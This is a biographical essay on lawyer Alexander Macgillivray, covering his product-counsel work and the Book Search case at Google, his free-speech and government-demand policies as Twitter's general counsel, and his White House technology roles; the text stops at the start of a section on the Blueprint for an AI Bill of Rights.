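# Alexander Macgillivray: from Google and Twitter lawyer to White House technology official

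## Education and legal work at Google

Alexander Macgillivray, who goes by "amac" online, is an American lawyer and technologist who has worked for a Silicon Valley law firm, Google, Twitter and two presidents. Most of his work has concerned the rules for internet services and, in later years, artificial intelligence. Both of his government posts were on the team of the US chief technology officer (US CTO), which is part of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). The US CTO advises the president on technology policy and on the government's own use of technology.

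| Years | Post | What the post involves |
|---|---|---|
| Until 2003 | Litigator, Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati | Representing a law firm's clients in lawsuits |
| 2003–2009 | Product and intellectual property lawyer at Google, by the end deputy general counsel | Advising on the law of new products, in a rank just below the company's chief lawyer |
| 2009–2013 | General counsel, Twitter | Serving as the company's chief lawyer |
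| 2014–2017 | Deputy US CTO under President Obama | Assisting the US CTO on technology policy |
| Biden administration | Principal deputy US CTO | Serving as the senior deputy in the same team |

Reuters' *Obama names former Google, Twitter officials to White House tech jobs* (2014) gives the dates of Macgillivray's time at Twitter, and Just Security's *Alexander Macgillivray* gives those of his first White House post. Short biographies differ on when he joined Google and what his title was. Mangalindan's *5 of tech's most powerful lawyers* (2012) reports that he arrived in 2003 and stayed six years, and Tech Monitor also gives six years. A Dutch report, Advocatie's *Twitter ziet legal counsel Alex Macgillivray vertrekken*, gives eight, which would put the start in 2001. It is the only one to give that figure, so 2003 is the better date.

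Macgillivray held two different titles at Google in 2009. A Library Journal report from March, reproduced in *Google's Alexander Macgillivray on the Google Book Search Settlement* (2009), calls him associate general counsel for products and intellectual property. By July he was deputy general counsel, according to both the New York Times item reprinted in *Twitter Nabs a Lawyer from Google* (2009) and the Berkman Klein Center's listing for a talk he gave that month. A promotion in the spring or early summer would explain the difference.

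### Princeton, Harvard and Wilson Sonsini

Macgillivray has a BA from Princeton in reasoning and decision-making, a subject he returns to in his later writing on AI policy. He also holds a New Jersey certificate to teach elementary school, according to Data & Society's *Alexander “amac” Macgillivray*.

He went on to Harvard Law School because of its Berkman Center for Internet & Society (now the Berkman Klein Center), then a new research centre on internet law. Harvard Law School's *Building Cyberspace* identifies him as a second-year student and research associate at the centre. He said in it that only Berkeley and Stanford could compete with Harvard, and he attributed their appeal to being near Silicon Valley. He also said that a person could easily work 90 hours a week at the centre.

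He spent some of those hours on software. According to a Berkman Klein Center chronology, he launched a program called Rotisserie in September 1998 with Wendy Seltzer and two teachers at the law school, Charles Nesson and Jonathan Zittrain. In each round of a class discussion, every student answered a question by a deadline, and Rotisserie then sent each answer to a classmate for a reply. The next spring, Macgillivray and Seltzer were teaching fellows for the Berkman Center's *The Law of Cyberspace* (1999), a course that Zittrain and Andrew McLaughlin taught at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. McLaughlin later became a deputy US CTO under Obama, some years before Macgillivray did.

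After Harvard, Macgillivray joined Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati, a prominent Silicon Valley firm, where FOSI's *Alexander Macgillivray* lists him as a litigator. A litigator usually works on a product only after someone has sued over it, when the design is finished and only its legal meaning is left to argue about.

He kept much of that work at Google. He represented the company in Viacom's copyright suit against YouTube, which Google owned, and dealt with complaints from the Associated Press that Google misused its articles. His farewell blog post, as summarised by Vator in July 2009, listed Google's refusal to hand over its users' search queries among the fascinating parts of the job. The Justice Department had asked for the queries, not the Supreme Court, as Vator reported. In March 2006 a federal judge in California let the department have a sample of web addresses from Google's index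 but no queries. The post does not show how much of the company's refusal was Macgillivray's doing.

### Lawyers inside the product team

Other lawyers know Macgillivray for his idea of the product counsel, a company lawyer who works inside a product team from the design stage rather than only giving final approval. Product counsel differ from outside counsel, who work at independent firms, partly in how well they know the company. An outside lawyer answers the question the company sends. *The Role of Product Counsel*, published in the Association of Corporate Counsel's *ACC Docket*, notes that such advice may be more conservative and may not reflect the company's goals or inner workings.

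An in-house lawyer can be nearly as remote. If the team shows the lawyer a finished plan the week before launch, the lawyer can only approve or reject it, and by then any change is expensive.

Macgillivray explained the alternative in a talk at Santa Clara University on 6 October 2010, a year into his time at Twitter. Hear Ye!'s *Embedded lawyering* (2010) transcribes part of it. He began with the bad reputation of lawyers, which he was trying to repair in small ways. He held open office hours and bought the drinks at a happy hour every two weeks, so that colleagues would meet a lawyer who was not telling them "no". His more serious remedy was to embed lawyers in teams as early as possible and expect of them what a startup expects of anyone else, including offering product ideas and speaking up when a plan is silly for non-legal reasons.

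This kind of involvement teaches the lawyer what the product is for, and according to Macgillivray, everything else depends on that. A lawyer who knows the purpose can look for another way to achieve it. At best, he said, the lawyer can suggest a different design that gives users more and carries less legal risk. He had created a group at Google called Product Counsel to work this way, and by 2010 other companies were copying it.

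*Best Practices for Product Counsel* (Thurm, 2024) recounts some of the job's early history from Alex Paul, who has been a product counsel at several companies. Google considered calling the job "launch counsel" but dropped the name because the lawyers would also work on later updates to a product. The first product counsel were meant to be generalists in commercial, intellectual property and marketing law. Employers have since split the job into specialities such as privacy, financial technology and "integrity", which covers designs that resist fraud and abuse. In Stanford Law School's *How Agentic AI Is Redefining the Role of the Product Counsel*, interviewer Irene Liu recalls that people at Google used to describe the job as general counsel for the product.

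Macgillivray created the Google group, by his own account and that of several biographies, but the practice is older. Adrienne Go, who built a similar team at eBay, writes in the preface to a 2024 handbook from Globe Law and Business that lawyers in the car, insurance, food and medical industries were already advising on products in this way. Nicole Wong, another Google lawyer, probably deserves some of the credit too. In the Stanford interview, Mark Pike, a lawyer at the AI company Anthropic, mentions a blog post that she and Macgillivray wrote about the role's creation. Wong also preceded him as deputy US CTO (Primack, 2014, *Obama makes it official*).

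A case from ACC Docket illustrates the method. A software company updated its messaging feature and made two-factor authentication optional for its clients' users. Users had previously needed a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone, as well as their password, and clients might well have been relying on that. The company had to write to clients quickly about the change, and it planned to reverse the change in a later version, which would require a second notice.

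A lawyer in the design meeting who could only approve or reject the change would have had two poor options. Approval would weaken a protection that clients relied on, and the company might face claims if an intruder got in. Rejection would leave users with the annoyance that had prompted the proposal. A product counsel would first ask what that annoyance was. If users were tired of typing a code at every login, the lawyer could suggest keeping the second step but letting the product remember a trusted device for thirty days. Users would then type far fewer codes, and clients would keep most of the protection they expected. The company would owe clients a short description of a new feature instead of the warning it actually owed them. The thirty-day fix is only an illustration of the approach Macgillivray described. ACC Docket suggests only that a product counsel might have found a smoother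 solution.

Involving the product counsel early is useful even when no such fix exists. Thurm imagines a team training a language model on whale sounds. The counsel asks where the sounds came from, learns that the team took them off the internet, and immediately sees a copyright question to answer before anyone builds further.

The main objection is that a lawyer who belongs to the team may stop being independent of it. Lawyers who work towards the same launch date as engineers for months, and want the engineers to keep inviting them, have reasons to find a risk acceptable. Go writes in her preface that her team at eBay cultivated a "start with yes" mindset, "sometimes silencing alarm bells in our heads". ACC Docket describes in-house lawyers' instincts as more closely aligned with the company's interests and counts this as an advantage, but a sceptic could cite it as a reason for concern.

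In the Santa Clara talk, Macgillivray answered that startups often look to their lawyers as part of the company's "ethical backbone", and that this is worth little unless the lawyers have a say while the product is still being developed. That seems right, since a lawyer who first sees a plan on the eve of launch may be independent and still have no influence. But his answer is about whether lawyers are heard, and it doesn't address the objection about what they will still be willing to say.

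Professional rules help a little. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, an in-house lawyer's client is the organisation, not the manager, and the lawyer owes it independent judgment. A company can also keep legal review before launch while embedding lawyers in product teams. Pike says that Anthropic's product lawyers try to get involved well before launch and still review everything that involves legal guidance before it ships. It is hard to know whether embedded lawyers in general stop more bad designs or fewer, because most of the testimony comes from people who have held the job and like it.

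A small episode from Macgillivray's years at Google suggests that outsiders remain useful. Joho the Blog's *Google session* describes a talk he gave at Oxford, at about the time Google was bidding to build a wireless network for San Francisco. During the talk, Zittrain, a law professor with no stake in the product, checked Google's user terms. He found that they promised users notice if a sale of the company transferred their data to a new owner, but gave them no way to opt out. Macgillivray was receptive, consistent with his view of the job, and said he would raise the issue at headquarters.

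### Google Book Search

A lawyer cannot always find a product design that is both better and legally safer. In 2004 Google announced that it would scan the collections of several large libraries and make the text searchable. Many of the books were still in copyright, and Google had not asked the copyright owners for permission. The Authors Guild, which represents writers, sued in September 2005, and five large publishers sued a month later.

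Unless the owner of an in-copyright book has agreed to more, readers see only a list of search results with "snippets". As the appeals court later described the system, Google divides each page into eight horizontal strips. A search shows at most three strips from a book, and repeating the search shows the same strips. One strip on every page and one whole page in every ten never appear. Google shows no snippets from dictionaries, cookbooks or books of short poems, where a single strip might be all a reader needs.

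These limits greatly reduce the risk that the display will replace the book. They do nothing about the copying behind it, because nobody can search the full text of a book without first copying all of it. For that, Google relied on fair use, the rule in American copyright law that permits some copying without permission. Courts weigh four factors:

- the purpose of the use, and especially whether it is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new and does not merely repackage the original;
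- the nature of the copied work;
- how much of the work the user took;
- the effect on the market for the work.

Google argued that an index serves a different purpose from a book and does not compete with it. The authors and publishers replied that Google was copying millions of entire works for commercial gain. No court had ruled on copying of this kind at this scale, and a loss could have been ruinous because American law lets a court award damages for each work infringed.

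In October 2008 the parties announced a settlement. Mangalindan credits Macgillivray with leading the attempt to settle, and the New York Times item of July 2009 describes him as "spearheading" it. Google would pay $125 million. At least $45 million would go to copyright owners whose books it had already scanned, normally at $60 a book. Another $34.5 million would set up a Book Rights Registry, run by representatives of authors and publishers, to find owners and pay them. Most of the rest would cover the plaintiffs' legal costs.

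Under the more ambitious, forward-looking part, Google could sell online access to whole books, sell subscriptions to universities and other institutions, and run advertising. It would keep 37 percent of the revenue and pass 63 percent to the owners through the Registry. Owners of books still in print had to opt in, while out-of-print books were included unless the owner objected.

That default mattered most for orphan works, which are books whose rights holders nobody can find. A class settlement binds every member of the class who does not opt out, and this class included nearly everyone with an American copyright interest in a book. The owner of an orphan work would never hear of the settlement or opt out of it, and so would license the book to Google without knowing it. Under the original text, money that such owners failed to claim within five years would go first to the Registry's running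 costs and then to other rights holders.

Macgillivray publicly defended the settlement on 13 March 2009, on the last panel of a conference at Columbia University. Library Journal found him a bit pugnacious. He argued that researchers in fields such as automated translation would gain enormously from the collection, and that over the long term their work might even bring "more peace in the world". He also said that disabled readers would gain access to far more books, citing an endorsement from the National Federation of the Blind. On 21 July, with his move to Twitter already public, he defended the settlement again at the Berkman Center and took questions on its pros and cons.

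The centre's announcement for the July event included the critics' main charge. One company and one registry would control the new library, which would hold millions of orphan works that no competitor could lawfully include. Although the licence was formally non-exclusive, a rival could not buy the same rights, because the Registry could not license books for owners who had never come forward. Its only option was to scan the books without permission, wait for a class action and hope to settle on similar terms. The library would offer nothing to readers outside the United States.

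At Columbia, Robert Darnton, Harvard's university librarian, had said he feared that Google would become another Elsevier, the journal publisher whose subscription charges many research libraries resent, "but magnified by a hundred times". He also feared that no authority would have the power to enforce fair pricing. Darnton was also unimpressed by the plan to give each public library one free terminal, although Google said it would consider more for larger libraries.

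Macgillivray's points and Darnton's do not really conflict. A collection can greatly benefit translators and blind readers and still be a monopoly that overcharges libraries. The settlement even passes the test of the Santa Clara talk, because it offered users much more than snippets and removed most of Google's legal risk. It served would-be competitors, absent owners and the libraries that would have to pay poorly. A product team would not think of these groups as its users, so a lawyer embedded in the team could easily miss them.

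Other lawyers handled the rest of the case. In September 2009 the Justice Department, which had been looking into the antitrust issues, urged the court not to approve the settlement as it stood. In November the parties filed an amended version that, among other changes, appointed an independent trustee for unclaimed works. Judge Denny Chin rejected that version in March 2011. He reasoned that the settlement went far beyond the lawsuit, which had been about scanning and snippets, because it would license the sale of entire books. He also found that it would reward Google for copying without permission by giving it a significant advantage over competitors, and that Congress should decide the question of orphan works. He noted that some 6,800 class members had opted out, an extraordinarily high number, and suggested that a settlement that owners had to opt into might fare better.

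The publishers settled with Google in 2012, but the authors continued their lawsuit. In November 2013 Chin ruled that the scanning, the search function and the snippets were fair use. The federal appeals court in New York, the Second Circuit, upheld this in October 2015. Judge Pierre Leval's opinion for the court said that the case tested the boundaries of fair use, but found the search function highly transformative. The court accepted the snippets largely because they were small and scattered, and because Google withheld too much of each book for a patient searcher to assemble a substitute. The product's design was therefore a large part of its legal defence, although the court record does not show which lawyers or engineers at Google chose the limits.

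The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2016. Stanford Law School's *Kent Walker, JD ’87*, a profile of Google's general counsel at the time, describes the outcome as the end of a decade-long legal battle. The outcome gave Google less than the settlement would have, since fair use covered search and snippets but not the sale of whole books. Google also gained no exclusive rights, because any competitor may rely on the same precedent. Fair use also provided one of the benefits that Macgillivray had promised at Columbia. In 2014, in a separate case about HathiTrust, a digital library that holds many of Google's scans, the Second Circuit held that giving blind and other print-disabled readers access to the full text was fair use.

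## Twitter's general counsel, 2009–2013

Macgillivray turned Twitter down the first time. In *AI Policy Under Technological Uncertainty* (2024), a podcast interview with Alan Rozenshtein and Matt Perault, he recalled thinking that the service was all about the Kardashians and what people were eating for lunch. He later changed his mind and started as general counsel in September 2009.

Macgillivray's early work was mostly about trademarks and impersonation, according to a Guardian profile that Raw Story republished. His job soon expanded well beyond law, and Just Security lists him as also heading corporate development, public policy, communications, and trust and safety. Most of his staff worked in trust and safety, which sets and enforces an online service's rules on abuse, harmful content and user protection. In October 2010, according to Hear Ye!, he managed 22 people in that group, four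 in government relations and legal, and four in user communications. He was therefore responsible both for deciding when to fight a government in court and for the team that suspended accounts.

Corporate development includes buying other companies, and in November 2011 Twitter bought Whisper Systems, a small maker of software for encrypting text messages and phone calls. Macgillivray told Rozenshtein and colleagues that he had been part of "buying Signal" and then spinning it off into a nonprofit, but this greatly simplifies the history. The encrypted messaging app Signal did not yet exist under that name. Twitter released Whisper Systems' code for anyone to use, and the company's co-founder, Moxie Marlinspike, left Twitter in 2013 and continued developing it. The nonprofit Signal Foundation dates from 2018.

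### "The Tweets Must Flow"

Macgillivray's team tried to keep posts up wherever it could. When someone demanded that Twitter remove a post or hand over a user's data, the lawyers checked whether the law required it. If they were allowed to, they told the user about the demand so that the user could object. If Twitter had to comply, it was supposed to do so as narrowly as the law permitted.

On 28 January 2011, during the uprising in Egypt, Macgillivray and Twitter co-founder Biz Stone published *The Tweets Must Flow* on the company blog (Stone and Macgillivray, 2011). They wrote that Twitter removed illegal posts and spam but tried to keep such exceptions narrow and not to remove posts for their content. Their practical reason was that nobody at Twitter could review more than a hundred million posts a day, and their ethical reason was that almost every country recognises freedom of expression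 as a human right.

The practical reason explains why Twitter didn't read posts before publishing them, but not why it should leave a post up after somebody complains about it. The policy relies on the ethical reason to justify that, though Stone and Macgillivray acknowledged that many countries think free expression has limits.

Twitter became known in these years as "the free speech wing of the free speech party". Sources differ on who coined the phrase, but Macgillivray is the most likely author, because Dick Costolo, Twitter's chief executive, called it his general counsel's motto at a conference in October 2011. The privacy blogger Dissent (2011) reproduced part of the Telegraph's report of Costolo's remarks in *Twitter chief*. Moran (2012), in *Mind Your Tweets*, attributes the phrase to Costolo himself, citing his use of it at the conference. BusinessTech's *Twitter top legal rep steps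 down* (2013) reports that Macgillivray has been credited with it. Chander and Le (2023) also credit him, at the head of an article in the Iowa Law Review, but their footnote cites the Telegraph's reporter, so they don't provide independent evidence. Jack Dorsey, a Twitter co-founder, said in 2018 that the line had been a joke and never the company's mission.

### Country-withheld content

Laws on speech conflict. Germany and France ban pro-Nazi material that American law protects, and until 2012 Twitter could obey such a ban only by deleting the post for everyone. A German rule then decided what people in Brazil could read. On 26 January 2012 the company announced an alternative in Twitter's *Tweets still must flow* (2012). The practice, which it called country-withheld content, works in five steps:

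1. A government or another party with legal authority sends Twitter a request about a particular post or account.
2. Twitter's staff review the request and act only if they believe it is valid and applicable.
3. Twitter hides the post or account in that country and leaves it visible everywhere else.
4. Readers in the country see a box marked "Tweet withheld" or "@Username withheld" where the material would have been. Twitter also tries to tell the user.
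5. Twitter passes the demand to Chilling Effects, a public archive of removal requests, where anyone can read it.

Twitter ruled out screening posts before they appeared. Its users were sending a billion posts every four days, and it called such filtering "neither desirable nor realistic". From 2012 it also published a twice-yearly report on government requests. According to Scientific American's *Twitter Sees a Surge in Government Information Requests*, Costolo argued that users have a right to know about requests for their information so that they can fight them.

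The announcement still drew a barrage of complaints, many from Twitter's own users, that the company was giving in to attacks on free speech, especially in countries with repressive governments (Nakashima, 2012). Costolo replied that the policy kept posts available to the rest of the world.

Whether that is a good answer depends on what Twitter would have done otherwise. If it would have deleted the post everywhere, withholding it in one country is better for speech. But if it would have refused the demand, as it might have where it had no office and little to lose, the policy takes the post away from local readers, who are the people a dissident mainly writes for. Twitter let users correct the country in their account settings, so a determined reader could get around the block by choosing another one.

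### Demands from governments

The first big test, over users' data, came before the new policy. On 14 December 2010 a federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered Twitter to give the Justice Department records on accounts linked to WikiLeaks, which had just begun to publish leaked American diplomatic cables. The accounts included those of Birgitta Jonsdottir, a member of Iceland's parliament, and two computer specialists, Jacob Appelbaum and Rop Gonggrijp. The government wanted records from November 2009 onwards but not the contents of messages, according to Midpage's *In re § 2703(d) Order 10GJ3793* (2011). It had to show only reasonable grounds to think such records were relevant to a criminal investigation, a lower standard than for a search warrant.

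The court had sealed the order, so Twitter couldn't tell the users about it. Twitter asked the court to lift the secrecy, the government agreed, and the court unsealed the order on 5 January 2011, according to EPIC's *In re Twitter Order Pursuant to 2703(d)*. Three weeks later the three users asked the court to cancel the order. They lost in March, partly because the magistrate judge held that they had no standing, or legal right to bring the challenge, when the government sought records about them rather than the contents of their messages. A district judge upheld the ruling in November and in January 2012 refused to suspend the order during an appeal. The users did not appeal against the order itself, so Twitter had to comply. They appealed over the secrecy of related court papers but lost in January 2013, according to ACLU's *Twitter Wikileaks Court Order*.

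Twitter challenged the secrecy of the Justice Department's order, while the users challenged the demand itself, although press accounts often describe Macgillivray as fighting the department. Twitter's challenge still mattered, because the public learned of the order as a result. The ACLU, which represented Jonsdottir, thought it likely that other companies had received orders that remained secret.

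The case also showed that the promise to notify users does little good if a court won't hear their objections. Malcolm Harris had the same problem a year later. Police had arrested him and some 700 other Occupy Wall Street protesters on the Brooklyn Bridge in 2011, and he said that officers had led them onto the roadway. In January 2012 Manhattan prosecutors, apparently hoping to disprove this, subpoenaed Twitter for his posts and user information from 15 September to 31 December 2011, according to Judge Matthew Sciarrino's *Decision and Order*. Sciarrino ruled in April that Harris had no standing to challenge the subpoena.

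This time Twitter took up the user's case and asked the court to quash the order. It argued, among other things, that its terms let users keep their rights in what they post. Sciarrino rejected most of the motion on 30 June. Twitter held out until it faced fines for contempt of court, according to *Facing Fines for Contempt, Twitter Produces Defendant's Tweets*, and gave the judge the posts on 14 September. Harris told reporters that he was grateful for what Twitter had done so far but disappointed by the decision. His lawyer said that Twitter was "essentially giving up the fight", according to The World (2016). In December Harris pleaded guilty to disorderly conduct and received six days of community service. Reason's *Protester Whose Tweets Were Subpoenaed Pleads Guilty* (2012) reports that he did so to concentrate on appealing against the order for his posts.

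Not everyone thought the fight was worthwhile. In *Twitter hands over protester tweets in Occupy case* (2012), Joel Reidenberg, a privacy scholar at Fordham University, compared posting on Twitter to speaking on a street corner and called Harris's claim to privacy in the posts pretty weak. That view is fair for the posts, but the subpoena also covered Harris's email address and other account information, which he had not made public.

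In August 2012 the Indian government asked Twitter to take down posts that it considered inflammatory. Ethnic violence in the state of Assam had set off rumours of reprisals, and thousands of migrants from the north-east were fleeing cities such as Bangalore. Macgillivray's team "wrestled" with Indian officials, according to a New York Times profile that NDTV carried, and BusinessTech credits the team with resisting. Neither report gives the outcome. The government also ordered Indian internet providers to block some accounts, which Twitter's policies could not prevent.

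Twitter first withheld an account under the new policy in October 2012. The German state of Lower Saxony had banned a neo-Nazi group called Besseres Hannover, and the police in Hanover asked Twitter to close the group's account immediately. Twitter instead hid the account from readers in Germany, left it visible elsewhere and published the police letter. Macgillivray said that the company never wanted to withhold content but that it was good to have tools "to do it narrowly and transparently". Moran also cites Evgeny Morozov, a writer on internet censorship, who said that Silicon Valley's investors had been underwriting free speech around the world, which he did not think was sustainable.

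The German case was easy in some ways because Germany was a democracy, the ban was public and it targeted a single account. A harder case arose in France that same month, when a wave of antisemitic posts became one of the most popular topics on French Twitter. A Jewish students' group sued to learn who had written them, and Twitter could not meet that demand by hiding the posts in France. Tushnet (2014), in *HLR Free Speech Symposium*, notes that Ben Lee, one of Twitter's lawyers, spent months negotiating with the French government over the names. In January 2013 a Paris court ordered Twitter to identify the people who wrote the posts, and the company gave French prosecutors data on them that July.

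### The suspension of Guy Adams

Twitter's worst lapse of the period came on Monday 30 July 2012, when it suspended the account of Guy Adams, the Los Angeles correspondent of the British newspaper The Independent, for publishing private information. Adams had spent the opening days of the London Olympics mocking the coverage by NBC, the American broadcaster. He had posted the work email address of an NBC executive, Gary Zenkel, and urged people to complain. Twitter and NBC were partners for the Games, and CJR's *@GuyAdams is #suspended* (2012) described the suspicion among journalists that the partnership had played a part in the suspension.

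NBC told the Daily Telegraph that Twitter had alerted its social media department to the post and that the department had then filled in the complaint form, The Independent reported. Macgillivray restored the account the next day and apologised on the company blog. He explained that the team working with NBC had found the post and encouraged NBC to report it, and that the trust and safety team, not knowing this, had handled the report like any other. He wrote that Twitter "should not and cannot be in the business of proactively monitoring and flagging content", in a passage that Adams quotes at length in *Twitter backs down at last*.

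The apology was candid about the monitoring but less so about the rule, which Twitter still maintained Adams had broken. EFF, the digital rights group, pointed out that the rule exempted information already published elsewhere on the internet, and that Zenkel's address had been online for more than a year. On that reading, the suspension would have been wrong even if NBC had found the post on its own.

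A company that acts only on complaints can call itself neutral as long as its own staff don't solicit them. Twitter's staff had solicited one, so the company was choosing which speech to examine, and it chose criticism of a partner. Jonathan Zittrain, who had taught Macgillivray at Harvard, compared the pressure on Twitter to a magazine's temptation to pull an article that might upset a big advertiser. He said in The Guardian's *Twitter confronts ethics of commercial pressures in wake of Guy Adams 'mess'* (2012) that Twitter seemed to be trying to adopt the separation between editors and advertising that reputable magazines practise.

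Two weeks later Macgillivray phoned Adams, who had heard from nobody else at the company. Adams told the Guardian that Macgillivray was very affable and "just asked for advice on how not to screw up in the future".

### Free speech as good business

Macgillivray thought that defending users would also help Twitter commercially. According to the Times profile, whose opening appears as Stanford CIS's *Twitter's Free Speech Defender*, he called the fight for free speech a competitive advantage. "No one wants a pen that's going to rat them out," he told the newspaper, in a remark featured in Above the Law's *Quote of the Day*. If people choose a service partly because they trust it, spending money on a protester's case also helps the company keep users.

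Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the Times that Twitter would have to make money from its data and might then be unable to risk confrontation, though he did not predict that this would happen. The Adams affair had just shown that a single partnership could affect how Twitter applied its rules. Most of Twitter's users lived outside the United States, and as it opened offices abroad, it would have staff and revenue that foreign governments could act against.

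Twitter went public in November 2013. In May 2014 it withheld posts in Pakistan that officials there called blasphemous, and a Ukrainian nationalist account in Russia. It restored the Pakistani posts a month later. That October it sued the US government for the right to publish more about secret demands for user data. The company was still willing to go to court after its listing, but it might not have given way in Pakistan or Russia in 2011.

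Macgillivray later told Rozenshtein and colleagues that money seldom drove decisions at Google or Twitter while he was there, and that user growth, which he acknowledged is linked to money, mattered more.

### Harassment and the limits of the policy

A more damaging criticism is that the policy protected speakers but not the people they targeted. Fortune (2015) traces the company's free-speech commitment to Costolo and Macgillivray, and lists among its harmful effects "a vast outpouring of abuse and harassment" that Twitter struggled to handle. In July 2013 Caroline Criado-Perez, who had campaigned for a woman's portrait on British banknotes, received many rape and death threats on Twitter, and the company promised an easier way to report abuse. In early 2015 Costolo admitted in a leaked staff memo that the company had been bad at dealing with abuse for years.

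The approach in "The Tweets Must Flow" suits a dispute between a user and a state, where the company can side with the user. In a harassment case, both parties are users. The person being threatened rarely has a court order, and if she leaves the service, Twitter loses her speech. Twitter had rules against threats, and most of Macgillivray's staff worked on enforcing its rules, so principle alone doesn't explain the failure. But a company that prides itself on removing little has a reason to act slowly.

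Perault asked him in 2024 what he would have done differently. Macgillivray said that people wrongly imagine there is one ideal set of platform rules to discover, so they see every later change as something the company should have known from the start. He argued that the right rules change as communities change. Twitter, for example, needed new policies once brigading, in which many users descend on one target together, became a bigger problem. He said the rules would never be final, and he wasn't sure that anyone could run such huge platforms well.

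This argument is persuasive about why the rules of 2010 could not have suited 2013, but it is a weaker defence against the charge that Twitter was slow. Macgillivray conceded that how quickly a company adjusts is a fair question. Someone facing threats in 2013 was asking Twitter only to enforce the rules it already had.

### Departure

Macgillivray announced on 30 August 2013 that he was leaving Twitter. He wrote on his blog that he wanted to pursue his interests in the internet from other angles, spend time with the people close to him, and do some "goofing off". Twitter was preparing its stock listing at the time, and the press looked for other reasons. ABA Journal's *Twitter GC steps down, says he's ready for 'goofing off a bit'* repeats claims from the technology site All Things D that he wanted to go before the listing process began and that his relationship with Costolo was sometimes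 tense. The Guardian added gossip about a reorganisation of the legal department but called the departure largely amicable. None of these reports names a source for the tension.

The public policy group, which had reported to Macgillivray, now reported directly to Costolo. Vijaya Gadde, who had run Twitter's corporate and international legal work, became general counsel. Calo, who had pointed to the commercial pressures a year earlier, said the departure would not easily weaken Twitter's commitment to free speech and privacy. Macgillivray stayed on as an adviser to the legal, trust and safety, corporate development and public policy teams, according to Global Legal Post's *Around the house*.

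## Technology adviser in the Obama and Biden White Houses

On 4 September 2014, President Obama named Megan Smith, a Google vice president, as US chief technology officer and Macgillivray as one of her deputies, according to MIT News' *Obama names Megan Smith as Chief Technology Officer of the U.S*. Macgillivray had announced about a year earlier that he was leaving Twitter. In his new job he could mostly advise other people on their decisions, which gave him much less direct power than he had at Twitter, where he could restore a suspended account himself.

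### What the office can do

Obama had created the post of US CTO in 2009, and Smith was the third person to hold it. The Center for Presidential Transition's *Chief Technology Officer*, a job description for people entering government, lists four deputies and 20 to 25 full-time employees on the CTO's team. The team advised the president, coordinated technology work across agencies, recruited technical experts for "tours of duty", and published reports and requests for public comment.

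The office could not write binding rules or run services. Regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission make rules under powers from Congress, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, issues instructions that federal agencies must follow. Other teams, such as the US Digital Service, build and repair government websites. If the CTO's staff thought a benefits website collected too much personal data, they could complain to the agency or to OMB, but could not order a change or rewrite the code.

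Smith's office argued on its White House page, *Office of the Chief Technology Officer*, that every policy team needs technologists just as it needs economists and lawyers. Macgillivray had argued in much the same way at Google for putting lawyers in product teams.

### The Obama term, 2014–2017

Reuters reported that Macgillivray would advise on big data, privacy, the internet and intellectual property. The office also worked on artificial intelligence, self-driving cars, police data and many other subjects in these years, but few public records show which deputy handled each one.

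Macgillivray had some part in recruiting. In May 2015, he and Smith wrote a blog post welcoming computer scientist Ed Felten as another deputy US CTO. Nextgov's *NSA Critic Named No. 2 White House Tech Official* (2015) notes that Felten disapproved of some of the government's policies.

That December, Macgillivray and Felten were among the officials who met civil society groups to discuss encryption, according to people who attended. James Comey, the FBI director, wanted companies to be able to unlock encrypted data when a court ordered it. Many technologists replied that such a "backdoor" would probably contain bugs that criminals could exploit. The administration had decided in October not to seek legislation, but the attacks in Paris and California had revived calls for it. More than 100,000 people had signed a petition asking Obama to oppose backdoors publicly.

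The officials mostly listened, according to *White House Meets With Privacy Advocates About Encryption*, a Washington Post report carried by NDTV. They said they were not seeking legislation at the time and that policymakers needed a better technical education. Macgillivray knew about encryption from Twitter's purchase of Whisper Systems, but the report does not attribute a view to him.

His role is clearest in data portability, a person's ability to download the information a service holds about them. On 30 September 2016, he and Jay Shambaugh, of the president's Council of Economic Advisers, asked for public comments in the White House's *Exploring Data Portability*. They noted that people disagreed about what the term covered. A music service, for example, might let a listener export the playlists she made but not her listening history or the service's guesses about her taste. It might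 also show her the data on a screen without giving her a file that a rival service could read.

Macgillivray and Shambaugh expected portability to make it easier to keep backups and change services, which would increase competition. They also warned that companies might invest less in customers who could easily leave, and that a criminal who broke into an account might find it easier to take everything. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2016), a digital rights group, addressed its reply to Macgillivray by name. Comments closed on 23 November, two months before Obama left office, and the request could not oblige any company to act.

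Macgillivray advised on rules that could affect his former employers. Nicole Wong, whom he succeeded, had also held senior legal jobs at Google and Twitter. Critics of such moves usually object that officials may keep their old employer's assumptions or hope to work there again. No prominent critic seems to have made this charge against Macgillivray. The Washington Post's *White House names Google's Megan Smith the next Chief Technology Officer* (2014) described him and Smith as widely respected, and the think tank ITIF (2013) had welcomed Wong's expected appointment. LittleSis' *White House Executive Office*, a database of officials' connections, lists Macgillivray and Wong under Twitter.

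The office's case for including technologists is a partial reply, because it explains why the government needs technical knowledge but not why so much of it should come from two companies. Felten's career showed that universities could supply it too. The portability request is weak evidence of independence from Google, because Google had let users export their data since 2011. Better evidence is that Macgillivray did not return to Google or Twitter when the term ended.

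### Between administrations

In January 2018 he joined the board of Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology. According to the institute, he said he was "coding, writing, and doing short-burst projects" with organisations that were deciding what to do next. He also served on the board of Creative Commons, a nonprofit that publishes widely used copyright licences.

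He was on the founding team of Alloy.us, which supplied voter data to Democratic and progressive groups. He also co-founded the Trust & Safety Professional Association, whose members do the kind of work most of his Twitter staff had done. He then worked on President Biden's transition team.

Macgillivray returned to OSTP in December 2021 as principal deputy US CTO. In a tweet reported by ExecutiveGov, he said his top priority would be to hire more technologists. Biden had not nominated a US CTO, so Macgillivray "effectively ran" the office, according to Bloomberg Law's *Biden Artificial Intelligence Aide Departs White House Tech Team* (2023). As a deputy assistant to the president, he ranked lower than Smith, who had been an assistant to the president.

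### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

On 4 October 2022, OSTP published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding 73-page document. It is the best-known American example of rights-based AI policy, which starts from the protections owed to people affected by AI systems rather than from the systems' technical properties. The Blueprint applies to automated systems that could "meaningfully impact" people's rights, opportunities or access to critical needs. It would therefore cover a simple formula that decides who receives housing aid, but probably not a far more sophisticated program that recommends songs.

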